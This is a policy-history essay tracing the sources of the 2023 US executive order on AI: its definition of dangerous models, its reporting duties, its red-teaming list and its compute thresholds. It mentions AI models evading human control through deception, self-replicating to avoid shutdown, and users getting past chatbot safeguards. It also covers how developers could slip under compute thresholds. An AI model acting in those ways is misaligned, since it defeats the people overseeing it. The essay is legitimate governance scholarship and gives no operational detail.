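On 12 July Kamala Harris held another meeting, with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* lists the heads of the AFL-CIO (the country's largest union federation), the National Fair Housing Alliance and AARP (which represents older Americans). Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, also attended, and her organisation published her remarks (CDT 2023). Deepfakes and fraud came up, according to CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI*. According to the readout, everyone wanted AI policy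 to centre on the rights of workers, consumers and communities.

The order includes something for most of these groups: guidance on housing discrimination, a report on AI and jobs, and measures against the kind of fakery used in phone scams. A Democratic administration would probably have wanted to act on housing and jobs anyway, so resemblance alone is no better evidence of influence here than it was for Matheny's broader proposals. But Biden publicly thanked civil rights leaders in the audience for their help with the order's civil rights provisions, while he never publicly credited RAND.

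They did not get everything they might have wanted. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who helped write the administration's AI principles, told the Associated Press that the use of AI by police and border agencies was among the government's hardest problems. Biden promised to develop best practices for AI in criminal justice.

### Did the companies want the rules?

In a more cynical version of the rival account, the leading companies got the order they wanted. Cruz hinted at this in his letter. Complying with a rule costs money for lawyers, testers and paperwork, and much of this cost is about the same for a large company as for a small one, so a start-up might give up over an expense that a company worth billions would barely notice. A market leader can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more.

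The companies behaved like supporters of the order rather than its targets. Keegan wrote that some executives had "practically begged for regulation", citing Altman's appeal to Congress in May. When the order came out, the White House (2023) published a collection of endorsements whose industry section opened with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Before the signing, the industry association TechNet had said that addressing AI's genuine risks was crucial. After signing, Biden returned to the microphone to thank the businesses for being "incredibly responsible" and for "educating us". Buchanan said the companies had repeatedly told officials that they supported the AI Safety Institute.

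All this shows that the companies had access and were comfortable with the result. It doesn't show that they wanted to burden their rivals, since a company might support a mild rule because it agrees with the rule, wants to look good, or fears that Congress will pass something worse. The White House also chose which endorsements to publish, so they are a poor guide to what the whole industry thought.

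Section 4.2 fits the cynical theory badly. A start-up would have needed an enormous amount of money to reach the threshold, which Alstott had put well above any existing system. The first companies to cross it were likely to be the ones that had been meeting the president, and they would then have to send reports. The order did not create a licence, which would have been much better at keeping newcomers out. The leading companies might also have wanted to restrain rivals that give away their model weights, but the order only started a public consultation on those models.

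The order could still have favoured the leading companies indirectly. Reporting duties might have been a first step towards licences, and companies already advising the government on testing would have been well placed to influence what came next. This is a reasonable worry about future policy, but it's weak evidence about who designed Section 4.

Some of the companies' usual opponents also praised the order. In Open Markets Institute's *Statement on the Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the head of the anti-monopoly group called it "enormously important". People who spend their careers looking for ways that big companies shut out competition should have been quick to notice if the order did so. But their praise should carry somewhat less weight because it came out on the day of the signing, when few people could have studied the full text. Accountable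 Tech's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), for instance, applauded the order's "premarket testing requirements", which is closer to how Biden described the order than to what was in it.

### How much public alarm explains

Alarm after ChatGPT's release best explains why the order appeared in 2023. People had worried about catastrophic AI risk for years without getting a comparable order from a president, even while Matheny and Alstott were working in the White House. The most obvious change by the autumn of 2023 was that millions of people, including Biden, had seen what the new systems could do.

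Events in 2026 are a rough test of this part of the view, and they indicate that frightening new models can push even an unsympathetic White House towards reviewing them. President Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and people around him were openly hostile to effective altruism. Anthropic then built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes panic over the model and a "sea change" in Washington, and says the White House was considering an executive order. An order followed in early June. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in The Information that by August officials had completed a framework under which AI companies could submit models to the government before release.

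However, the framework that Trump's officials wrote was voluntary, while Biden's order required companies to report and based that requirement on training compute. Similar alarm led the two administrations to different rules, which suggests that the content depended on who was involved and what they already believed. The comparison is far from perfect, because Trump's staff disliked regulation more than Biden's did, and by 2026 they could look back at the 2023 order and decide what to avoid.

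Biden's known worries explain Section 4's labelling provisions well, and ordinary national security concerns could explain much of its work on cyberattacks. ABC News reported that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led the work on national security recommendations, so some of the section may have come from officials who had never thought much about rogue AI. The companies' earlier commitments help explain the provisions on test results. It is much harder to explain the reports on computing clusters, the threshold of 10^26 operations and the clause about AI systems evading human control from any of these sources.

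Someone else might have supplied those details if RAND had not, but Reed, Zients and Buchanan never said who, and most of the people known to have met Biden that summer wanted to discuss other subjects. RAND was replaceable only if someone else would have asked for the same things. An official told only to make AI safe, and to do it quickly, could have written a respectable order on deepfakes, discrimination and product testing without asking how many operations it took to train a model.

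## Where the definition of a dangerous model and the reporting duties came from

The clause about AI systems evading human control is hard to explain from the White House's own account, but it has the clearest outside source of anything in the order. Section 3(k), in the Federal Register text, covers models capable of "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) had given "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous ability. Two people writing separately would be unlikely to follow the awkward phrase "through means of" with the same two nouns.

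### Four examples and three clauses

*Frontier AI Regulation* is a white paper on how governments might deal with the most capable AI models before they do serious harm. Its authors wrote about "frontier AI" models, by which they meant highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They admitted that it wasn't clear where to draw the line, and offered four examples of abilities that might be over it:

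- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading very persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction from the user
- hacking of unprecedented power that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control

Section 3(k) of the order has three examples. They are the first, third and fourth of these, in the same sequence.

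The order's weapons clause seems to combine wording from two documents. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of a non-expert who could "design and synthesize" weapons. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in the same month mention lower "barriers to entry" for weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The order describes models that lower the barrier of entry for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons. The references to non-experts and synthesis match the paper, while those to the barrier, acquisition and use match the commitments. The order also added nuclear weapons, which are in neither list, but an American security official probably wouldn't have needed outside help to think of them.

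The cyber clause is weaker evidence because security specialists normally use the same language, and the drafters could have got it from almost any of them. The clause refers to "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", meaning software that finds flaws in other software and uses them to attack. Anderljung and colleagues warned in a footnote about automating the same two steps, and the company commitments also mention both.

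Nobody has publicly explained why the order omits the disinformation example. The drafters may have thought that Section 4.5, on labelling AI-generated content, already covered it. They may also have doubted that a law about national defence could be used to require reports on persuasive writing, or worried about free speech. The omission is awkward for Senator Cruz's argument that Section 4 was a plan to control speech, because the drafters, if they were working from the paper's list, removed the only item about speech.

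### The rest of the definition

Section 3(k) also describes a dual-use foundation model as one "trained on broad data" that "generally uses self-supervision" and works across a wide range of contexts. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. For instance, a model predicts the next word of a text, and its prediction is compared with the actual word. The order's wording closely follows *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues that popularised the term "foundation model". Anderljung and colleagues quoted Stanford's definition in their first footnote, including the part about self-supervision. The drafters could have found it there, in the Stanford report, or in any of the many other places that repeated it, so the similar wording is weak evidence of who influenced the order.

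The definition also requires a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters. In April, Matheny had suggested counting parameters, though with a higher example figure. The requirement doesn't come from Stanford's definition or the paper, which favored training compute as the measure.

The order describes the harm in standard government language. A model qualifies if it is good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. The list of these harms, which ends "or any combination of those matters", matches the one in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001's definition of critical infrastructure, which the order cites two entries earlier. The order also calls these models "dual-use", an old export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, whereas Anderljung and colleagues called them "frontier" models.

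Two further details make the definition harder for companies to escape. A model counts if somebody "could easily" modify it to be dangerous, and it counts even if its developer has added safeguards for ordinary users. Both points are also in the paper. Its definition was meant to include any foundation model that further training could make severely dangerous, and the paper describes how users kept finding ways around the safeguards on existing chatbots. But anyone who had followed the news about chatbots in 2023 could have made the point about safeguards.

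Section 3(k) draws on several sources, and only its list of dangers points clearly to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Someone familiar with federal security law probably combined the material.

### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The first group who had to report were companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing that they intended to. They had to keep the government informed about three things:

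1. Training. Companies had to report current and planned work on training these models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
2. Model weights. They had to say who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
3. Testing. They had to hand over red-teaming results and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

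The second group that had to report was wider, covering any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, built or held a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report the cluster, its location and its total computing power.

The reporting duty applied to "potential" dual-use foundation models because nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. The order therefore told the Secretary to define technical conditions for models and clusters, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, the duty covered models and clusters above numerical thresholds. A company whose training run exceeded the threshold had to report, whether or not it thought the model was dangerous.

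The clause on evading human control therefore had less legal effect than its wording suggests, which weakens the case for counting it as a victory for AI risk researchers. Without it, the same companies would have had to file the same reports, at least under the interim thresholds. The clause did record what the government was worried about, and it could have guided the Secretary's later conditions. It also showed other agencies what sort of model to consider when they wrote guidance or consulted the public.

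### The red-teaming list and the companies' promises

Companies were supposed to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, but the Secretary had only 90 days to start requiring reports. To cover the gap, the order named four subjects and required companies to report any red-team tests they had already done on them.

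These subjects came almost directly from the companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. In the first commitment, the companies promised to test major new models before release, paying particular attention to five subjects. The table compares those five subjects with the paper's four examples and the order's two lists.

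| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, four examples | Company commitments, red-teaming subjects | Order, Section 3(k) | Order, interim red-teaming list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical | Biological, chemical, radiological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evading control by deception | Yes | No | Yes | No |
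| Use of tools | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-replication | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | No | Yes | No | No |

The interim list has the first four of the companies' five subjects, in the same sequence. It leaves out the fifth, bias and discrimination, which the order deals with elsewhere. The companies had promised to test how models use tools, including whether they could control physical systems, and the drafters changed this to using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events". They also narrowed the weapons subject to biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, a danger Alstott had stressed to the Senate.

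The order's definition of a dangerous model and its interim list of reporting duties don't fit together very well. Deception is one of the three signs of a dangerous model in Section 3(k), but the interim list doesn't require any tests of deception. It does cover self-replication, which isn't in Section 3(k). This is a different worry about losing control, since a model that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down. The mismatch suggests that the drafters took the definition and the list from different documents and didn't spend much time reconciling them. Different people may also have drafted the two parts.

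The overlap with the commitments supports Ben Buchanan's account that the order turned the companies' promises about testing into a duty to show the results. The White House had planned something like this, describing the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies meant them to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, the administration also said in its July announcement that it was developing an executive order.

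However, the AI risk community could have influenced the order through the commitments. The Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Consumer groups and unions were not asking the White House to look into whether chatbots could do this. The idea of testing for it quite likely went from AI risk researchers to the companies, and then to the White House. An official who copied it from the commitments into the order might have seen it only as something the industry had already agreed to.

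The duty to report on model weights also came partly from the commitments. The companies had promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, to give access only to employees who needed it and to watch for insider threats. The order then required companies to report how they protected their weights. But the companies hadn't promised to tell the government about planned training runs, who held their weights or where their computing clusters were. Their promises on testing and public reporting covered only new releases more powerful than anything then available, so a company could have trained a very large model for its own use without breaking those promises.

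### Reporting in the paper

The paper proposed three main building blocks for regulation: safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards. Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators who don't understand an industry will misjudge what to regulate or how to regulate it. They described four ways for a government to get information about frontier AI: setting up a system for voluntary disclosure, requiring companies to disclose, auditing them, and protecting employees who report safety problems.

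Section 4.2(a) uses the second of these. It doesn't include audits, whistleblower protection or mandatory accident reports, which the paper also suggested. Anderljung and colleagues wanted strict limits on how much sensitive information the government stored and who could see it, but Section 4.2(a) sets no such limits of its own.

The paper's proposals on reporting are much less specific than its list of dangers. It didn't identify which American law could compel the reports or make a particular proposal about computing clusters. Matheny's April testimony had covered both subjects, so it is the more likely source of the mechanism. The paper may have helped make reporting seem like a normal first step in regulating AI, but as it noted, financial regulators and many others had been collecting reports from companies for decades.

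### Who wrote the paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors. The two corresponding authors were Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the Brookings Institution. Several others came from Anderljung's centre or from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Eight authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm, including four with OpenAI and two with Google DeepMind. The authors also included two people from the law firm Akin Gump and academics from Harvard, Toronto and UCLA.

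The paper's acknowledgements include Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, both of Open Philanthropy, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Bommasani, and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board. Being thanked did not necessarily mean supporting the paper. Jeremy Howard is also on the list, and he later publicly criticised proposals to license AI models. A note in the paper says that even its authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and some of them had only given detailed feedback or taken part in a workshop on a draft.

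The paper is hard to assign to either side of the argument about who shaped the order, because many of its authors belonged to the AI risk community but a third of them listed a company affiliation. Those companies included three of the seven that made commitments to the White House in the same month. If an official picked up the phrase about deception from someone at OpenAI, Cruz could correctly have called this the influence of either the AI risk community or industry.

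At least one author, Tantum Collins, had worked in the White House. Collins, listed under Harvard in the paper, had been an assistant director at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he oversaw work on AI and national security, according to his profile on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website. He later handled AI at the National Security Council under Biden, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House. Before joining the Office of Science and Technology Policy, he was a research scientist at DeepMind. He had also been a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Buchanan had worked too, according to his CSET profile.

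Neither GovAI nor the publisher dates Collins's government jobs, but he had evidently left the science office by the time the paper came out. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, an interview published 18 days before Biden signed the order, Wiblin and Harris (2023) presented him as having past experience in the White House. Collins described the National Security Council's work on AI without suggesting that he had ever worked there, so he probably joined it afterwards. None of this shows that he contributed to the order, or even that he wrote the paper's list of dangerous abilities.

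Another author, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, had a more public connection as a member of Biden's council of science advisers, which discussed AI in 2023. He could have recommended the paper to people at the White House, but his seat on the council isn't evidence that he did.

### How the wording could have reached the order

The match between the two phrases about deception is good evidence that the order's wording came from the paper, but it doesn't show how it got there. The paper was free online and covered exactly what the White House was working on, so a junior official could have found it with a search engine and copied a line without any of the authors knowing. RAND staff could have put the phrase into the drafts they reportedly sent. Somebody at one of the companies, or anybody who had seen the paper in draft at the authors' workshop, could also have passed it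 on.

The paper and the order could also share an older source. Anderljung and colleagues cited much earlier work on AI deception, and some of them had been writing about similar dangers before July. Researchers in a small field reuse each other's sentences, especially in lists of examples, and a phrase may have gone through several briefings and memos before anyone published it. This possibility weakens any claim that the order drew on one particular paper, but it doesn't much weaken the link to the AI risk community, since earlier memos about AI deceiving its developers would most likely have come from the same people.

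The paper is very unlikely to have borrowed from the order. The version now online is a revision made after the signing, so it could in principle include phrases from the order. But it still describes American policy as of mid-2023, mentioning a NIST framework and a request for public comments but no executive order. If the authors had reworked their main list of dangers to match the order, they would probably have updated that passage too.

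The drafters may have covered weapons and hacking without any influence from the AI risk community. Collins told Wiblin and Harris that some of this community's concerns "fit into preexisting national security priorities pretty well", and gave AI's effects on cyberattacks and biological risks as examples. He added that people whose work reduced these risks might not describe it the way an effective altruist would. Resemblances on those two subjects are therefore poor evidence of influence, except where the wording is unusually close. Collins didn't include deception by AI systems among his examples.

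### The missing licence

Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing, a much stronger measure than reporting. A government could require a licence to release a frontier model widely, as it does for new drugs, or even to develop one. They compared a development licence to American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest AI work, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 might be excessive.

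In a footnote, the July paper quoted a spring remark by RAND's president, Matheny: "I think we need a licensing regime". The paper and RAND, the two most likely outside sources for the order's rules on powerful models, were therefore not independent of each other. People at RAND very likely read the paper, too.

Biden's order included neither kind of licence. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article with the same main title as the paper, called the order an important first step. They thought reporting might make companies behave better, since a company would rather tell the government that it followed NIST's framework than admit it didn't. But they weren't sure the government could do anything if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. A few existing powers might have worked, such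 as the president's emergency authorities or the Federal Trade Commission's rules on unfair business practices, but Congress had designed none of them for this purpose. Anderljung and Korinek still wanted a regulator that could license the release of frontier models, and they thought companies might have to prove to it that the risks of the most dangerous systems were acceptable.

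## Where the compute thresholds came from

Section 4.2(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, sets three interim thresholds for reporting: 10^26 operations for training most models, 10^23 operations for training models mainly on biological sequence data, and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. The order gives no reason for any of these numbers.

### Why researchers wanted to count operations

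A company has to decide how well to guard a model before training it, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. A law meant to affect that decision needs a test that companies can apply to their plans. In an appendix on how a law might define frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted developers to know in advance whether the rules covered them. The definition could therefore depend on data, algorithms and computing power, but not on the finished model's test scores.

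Training compute meets this requirement. Developers plan it carefully because it costs so much, and they can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

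*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) provided evidence that compute tracks ability. It showed that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. A large amount of compute is therefore a good reason to test a model, but testers can't use it to predict what they will find.

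A high threshold also exempts small developers. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each chip cost $2 an hour and ran at 40 percent of its top speed. Adding 50 percent for bugs and failed runs brought the total to $104 million. He thought very few American companies had spent that much on a single training run, so universities and most start-ups could have ignored the rule.

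The most detailed defence of compute thresholds came after the order, in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Heim compared compute with several alternatives. He argued that parameter count is a poor guide to danger because a model with random weights can have many parameters and still be useless. Tests of dangerous abilities come too late, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them. The number of people a model affects is unknown before release. Heim rated compute only "medium to high" at tracking risk, below both tested abilities and actual impact, but preferred it as a trigger because it did well on every other criterion, including whether outsiders can check it. Cloud providers know how many chips a customer has used and for how long, and they can report this without seeing the customer's code or data.

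### Numbers in circulation before the order

Researchers were measuring training compute for years before anybody proposed regulating it. Pistillo and colleagues mention a 2018 estimate, based on data from OpenAI, that the growth in the largest training runs could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Researchers repeated the estimate in 2022 with better data and got 8 to 18 years. These were forecasts about progress and money, but by 2023 anyone who wanted a legal threshold could use the data behind them to see roughly where it would fall among existing models.

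Some people who wanted oversight of frontier AI defined it without a numerical threshold. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and others, defined frontier models as those that were close to or beyond the most capable existing models and also different from them in scale, design or behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues quote this definition. It is a reasonable description, but a company could dispute at length whether it covered a particular model.

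Matheny suggested a threshold of 10^27 bit operations in April, but converting that figure into the order's units requires an assumption. One way to count bit operations is to multiply each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The American export rules for AI chips used a similar measure from October 2022. By this method, 10^27 bit operations come to about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.25 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers. If Matheny counted this way, he recommended a threshold close to the order's 10^26 six months before Biden signed it.

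### What the appendix says about 10^26

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in the main text of *Frontier AI Regulation* only that regulators could start with models trained on some very large amount of computing. They gave a specific threshold in Appendix A.4 of the original July version, so they can't have taken it from the order.

They used 10^26 there twice. First they described a simple approach in which a regulator would treat any foundation model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. Later they suggested a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them. According to a footnote, that much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more, which is close to Clark's later figure.

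Neither use was a recommendation, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they had no definite one and that none of the approaches they described seemed fully satisfying. Some of them preferred to regulate any attempt to exceed existing abilities, perhaps by covering models trained with more compute than any system already in use. That threshold would rise automatically as companies released larger models. They also considered exempting any model that a regulator could expect to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. But a new model might have a better algorithm or better data, and a regulator would struggle to tell which differences mattered.

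The appendix also describes a loophole in which one developer could publish the weights of a model just below the threshold and another could continue training it until the total compute exceeded the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. The order's threshold for general models has no such lower tier.

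### Who chose the number

Alstott was about right when he told the Senate, two months or so after the paper appeared, that 10^26 operations was several times more than any existing system had used. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outsiders estimate it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^25) = 5.

Before the order, 10^26 appeared publicly as a possible regulatory line in the July paper and in Alstott's September testimony, and Matheny's April figure may be a third instance. An even earlier use may exist, since the July paper went through a workshop and received comments from dozens of people, including Heim, before it came out.

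Neither Heim nor Pistillo and colleagues say who chose 10^26 for the order, and Alstott did not tell the Senate where he got it. RAND staff could have put it in their drafts. But the paper was public, and the AI companies that employed some of its authors were talking to the White House all summer. A threshold above every existing model would have suited those companies, since it would not have covered any of their current products.

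The 10^26 figure is also easy to reach independently. Somebody who had decided to regulate by training compute and leave existing models alone would naturally look for a round number above GPT-4. A threshold of 10^25 would have included GPT-4, as the European Union's later threshold does. At 10^27, or fifty times GPT-4, the rule might have applied to nobody for years. The match between Alstott's testimony and the order is therefore much weaker evidence of contact than a match on a less obvious number, such as 7 × 10^25, would have been.

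The choice of compute as the trigger is better evidence of where the drafters got their ideas. The companies had limited their promises to models more powerful than those already available, without specifying a number of operations. Civil rights groups were asking for quite different tests. Researchers on catastrophic risk had put a compute threshold in writing and explained why a government might want one.

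Heim wrote that the order used 10^26 because of a judgment that no existing model had abilities of significant concern, even allowing for later improvements. The order's text contains no such judgment, and Heim gave no source. He may have heard this from someone involved, since he had spent the previous year discussing thresholds with governments and think tanks, or he may have inferred it from the number.

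### How big is a reportable cluster?

The order defined a large cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At top speed, a cluster like this would reach the threshold for a general model in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real clusters never run at top speed for long. At the 40 percent that Clark assumed, the same run would take 29 days. The drafters may have picked 10^20 so that the rule would cover any facility able to train a reportable model within about a month, though they could also just have liked round numbers.

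The number of chips this required in 2023 depends on the *precision* of the calculations, meaning how many bits a chip uses for each number. Lower precision is faster but less exact. Clark used Nvidia's 8-bit figures for the H100, then its newest chip for AI training, and its 16-bit figures for the older A100. The H100 is about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

| Chip and precision | Maximum operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 per second | Multiple of Alstott's 10,000 chips |
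|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 1.979 × 10^15 | about 50,500 | 5 |
| H100, 16-bit | about 0.99 × 10^15 | about 101,000 | 10 |
| A100, 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | about 320,500 | 32 |

The order did not specify a numerical precision. A company with 60,000 H100s would have been above the threshold if it counted 8-bit operations, and well below it if it counted 16-bit ones. This mattered to few companies in 2023. Inflection AI was building a cluster of 22,000 chips, which would have reached less than half the threshold even if all of them were H100s running at 8 bits.

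RAND's public proposals, 1,000 chips from Matheny and 10,000 from Alstott, were much stricter than the order's threshold for clusters. If RAND staff also wrote that clause, either they had changed their minds about the size or someone raised it afterwards.

Under the higher threshold, a company with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed could have reached 10^26 operations in about 146 days without having a reportable cluster. It would still have had to report the model. But under Alstott's version, the government would have learned about the hardware even if the owner didn't admit to training anything on it.

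### The line for biological models

The origin of the 10^23 threshold, which was not among Alstott's proposals, is less clear. Heim discusses the number without saying where it came from, as do Pistillo and colleagues. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their definition because they thought models built to find toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens might call for more targeted regulation.

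The most likely explanation for the 10^23 threshold is that someone applied the reasoning behind 10^26 to biological models. Heim wrote in April 2024 that the largest models trained mainly on biological sequences might have used only about 10^23 operations. One of them already appeared to meet the threshold. The 10^26 line was near the most advanced general models, so if the drafters wanted a similar line for biological models, 10^23 was an obvious choice.

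But compute thresholds lose one of their main attractions at this level, because a university laboratory could afford to reach it. On Clark's assumptions, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, or $104,000 with his allowance for mistakes. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could do that many operations in 17 minutes at top speed.

Heim, who supported compute thresholds in general, had reservations about the one for biological models. He pointed out that a developer could avoid it by adding enough other data that the model no longer counted as trained "primarily" on biological sequences. He suggested covering any model trained *with* such data instead. Different biological models might also need different thresholds, with a lower one for models that predict how a virus could escape the immune system than for those that predict what a protein does. Testing is another problem,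 because checking a model's dangerous predictions in a laboratory could itself be dangerous. He thought ordinary precautions, such as screening DNA orders and looking for pathogens in wastewater, would probably do more good.

The biological threshold also fits badly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a model trained on protein sequences may have neither tens of billions of parameters nor broad training data. Someone probably added the threshold separately without changing the definition. That person could have been a biosecurity specialist from the AI risk community, where fear of engineered pandemics was common, or an official who had worked on biological defence for years. Heim's doubts are slight evidence that compute researchers didn't ask for it.

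### Objections to compute as a measure of danger

Compute thresholds have had critics even among the people who first discussed them. Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and a year later published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites her paper and concedes that thresholds are "imprecise". The replies below come from Heim and from Pistillo and colleagues, but they aren't independent, because Heim co-wrote the article with Pistillo.

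One problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that, for language models, better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. If that rate held, then by 30 October 2026, three years after the signing, a developer could match a 10^26 model from the day of the signing with only

10^26 ÷ 2^(36/9) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

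This is less than a third of GPT-4's training compute. The estimate is uncertain because Heim found only a few papers on the subject, and their results varied widely. But with any steady improvement, models below a fixed threshold will become more and more capable.

Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A similar idea is to count "effective compute", which treats improvements in a developer's algorithms as extra operations. Heim thought effective compute was a bad basis for regulation, at least for now, because officials would have to choose a measure of performance, they could apply it only after training, and publishing the results might reveal a company's technical secrets. Pistillo and colleagues would rather let a regulator update a plain compute threshold, as the order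 did.

Heim also argued that the threshold did not have to fall as fast as algorithms improved. Society might develop better defences or find that models of a certain size were harmless, and the threshold could then rise. This argument works well if the purpose is to show the government what the newest models can do, but less well for a specific danger such as help with biological weapons. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone make a pathogen, an equally capable model trained later with a sixteenth of the compute could too, and the defences might not be ready.

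Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on selected examples, giving it tools or finding better ways to prompt it. Heim estimated that such methods could be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues give a range of up to 30 times. Even a fivefold gain would make GPT-4 as capable as an unimproved model trained with 10^26 operations, and a twentyfold gain would raise that to 4 × 10^26. If Heim was right about the drafters' reasoning, they must have been confident that GPT-4 would stay safe after such improvements.

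He answered that regulators should leave a safety margin when setting the threshold, and that he didn't expect later improvements to make up for several generations of larger training runs. He also advised counting only the main training run. He estimated that later training added about 1 percent to the total compute for language models, and up to about 10 percent in the largest known case. He was writing before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, so these percentages may now be far too low.

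A threshold on training also ignores computing done during use. A developer can get better results by having a model produce many answers and choosing the best, or by letting it work through a problem in steps. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledged that companies could shift computing from training to use and end up with an equally capable system below the threshold. They considered also counting the computing used for each answer, but thought this might be impractical because companies rarely publish that figure.

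Heim was less worried about deliberate evasion. He argued that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one, so a company trying to hide a large run by dividing it among cloud providers would need more than ten of them and would have trouble making the pieces work together. He also wasn't bothered that the industry had no standard way to measure training compute, because a small error wouldn't matter much when each generation was ten times larger. An error could still matter to a company whose run measured 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the order's threshold of 10^26.

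The most basic objection is that compute is a poor indicator of how dangerous a particular model is. Researchers once had MegaSyn, a drug design tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. Pistillo and colleagues report that it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed very little compute compared with a large language model. No threshold aimed at models like GPT-4 would cover such tools.

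Heim and Pistillo and colleagues accept this, but reply that a threshold is only a filter. Governments already set crude limits on vehicle weight, building height and how close boats may come to whales. Under Heim's plan, crossing the threshold would lead to tests of a model's capabilities, and the results would determine whether it faced stricter rules. The developer of a harmless model that crossed the threshold would then lose some time and have to do some paperwork.

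This is a fair answer about harmless models above the threshold, but it doesn't address dangerous models below it. The order required only reports for models above the threshold, so an imprecise threshold mattered less than it would have if those models had needed a licence.

### How the proxy has held up

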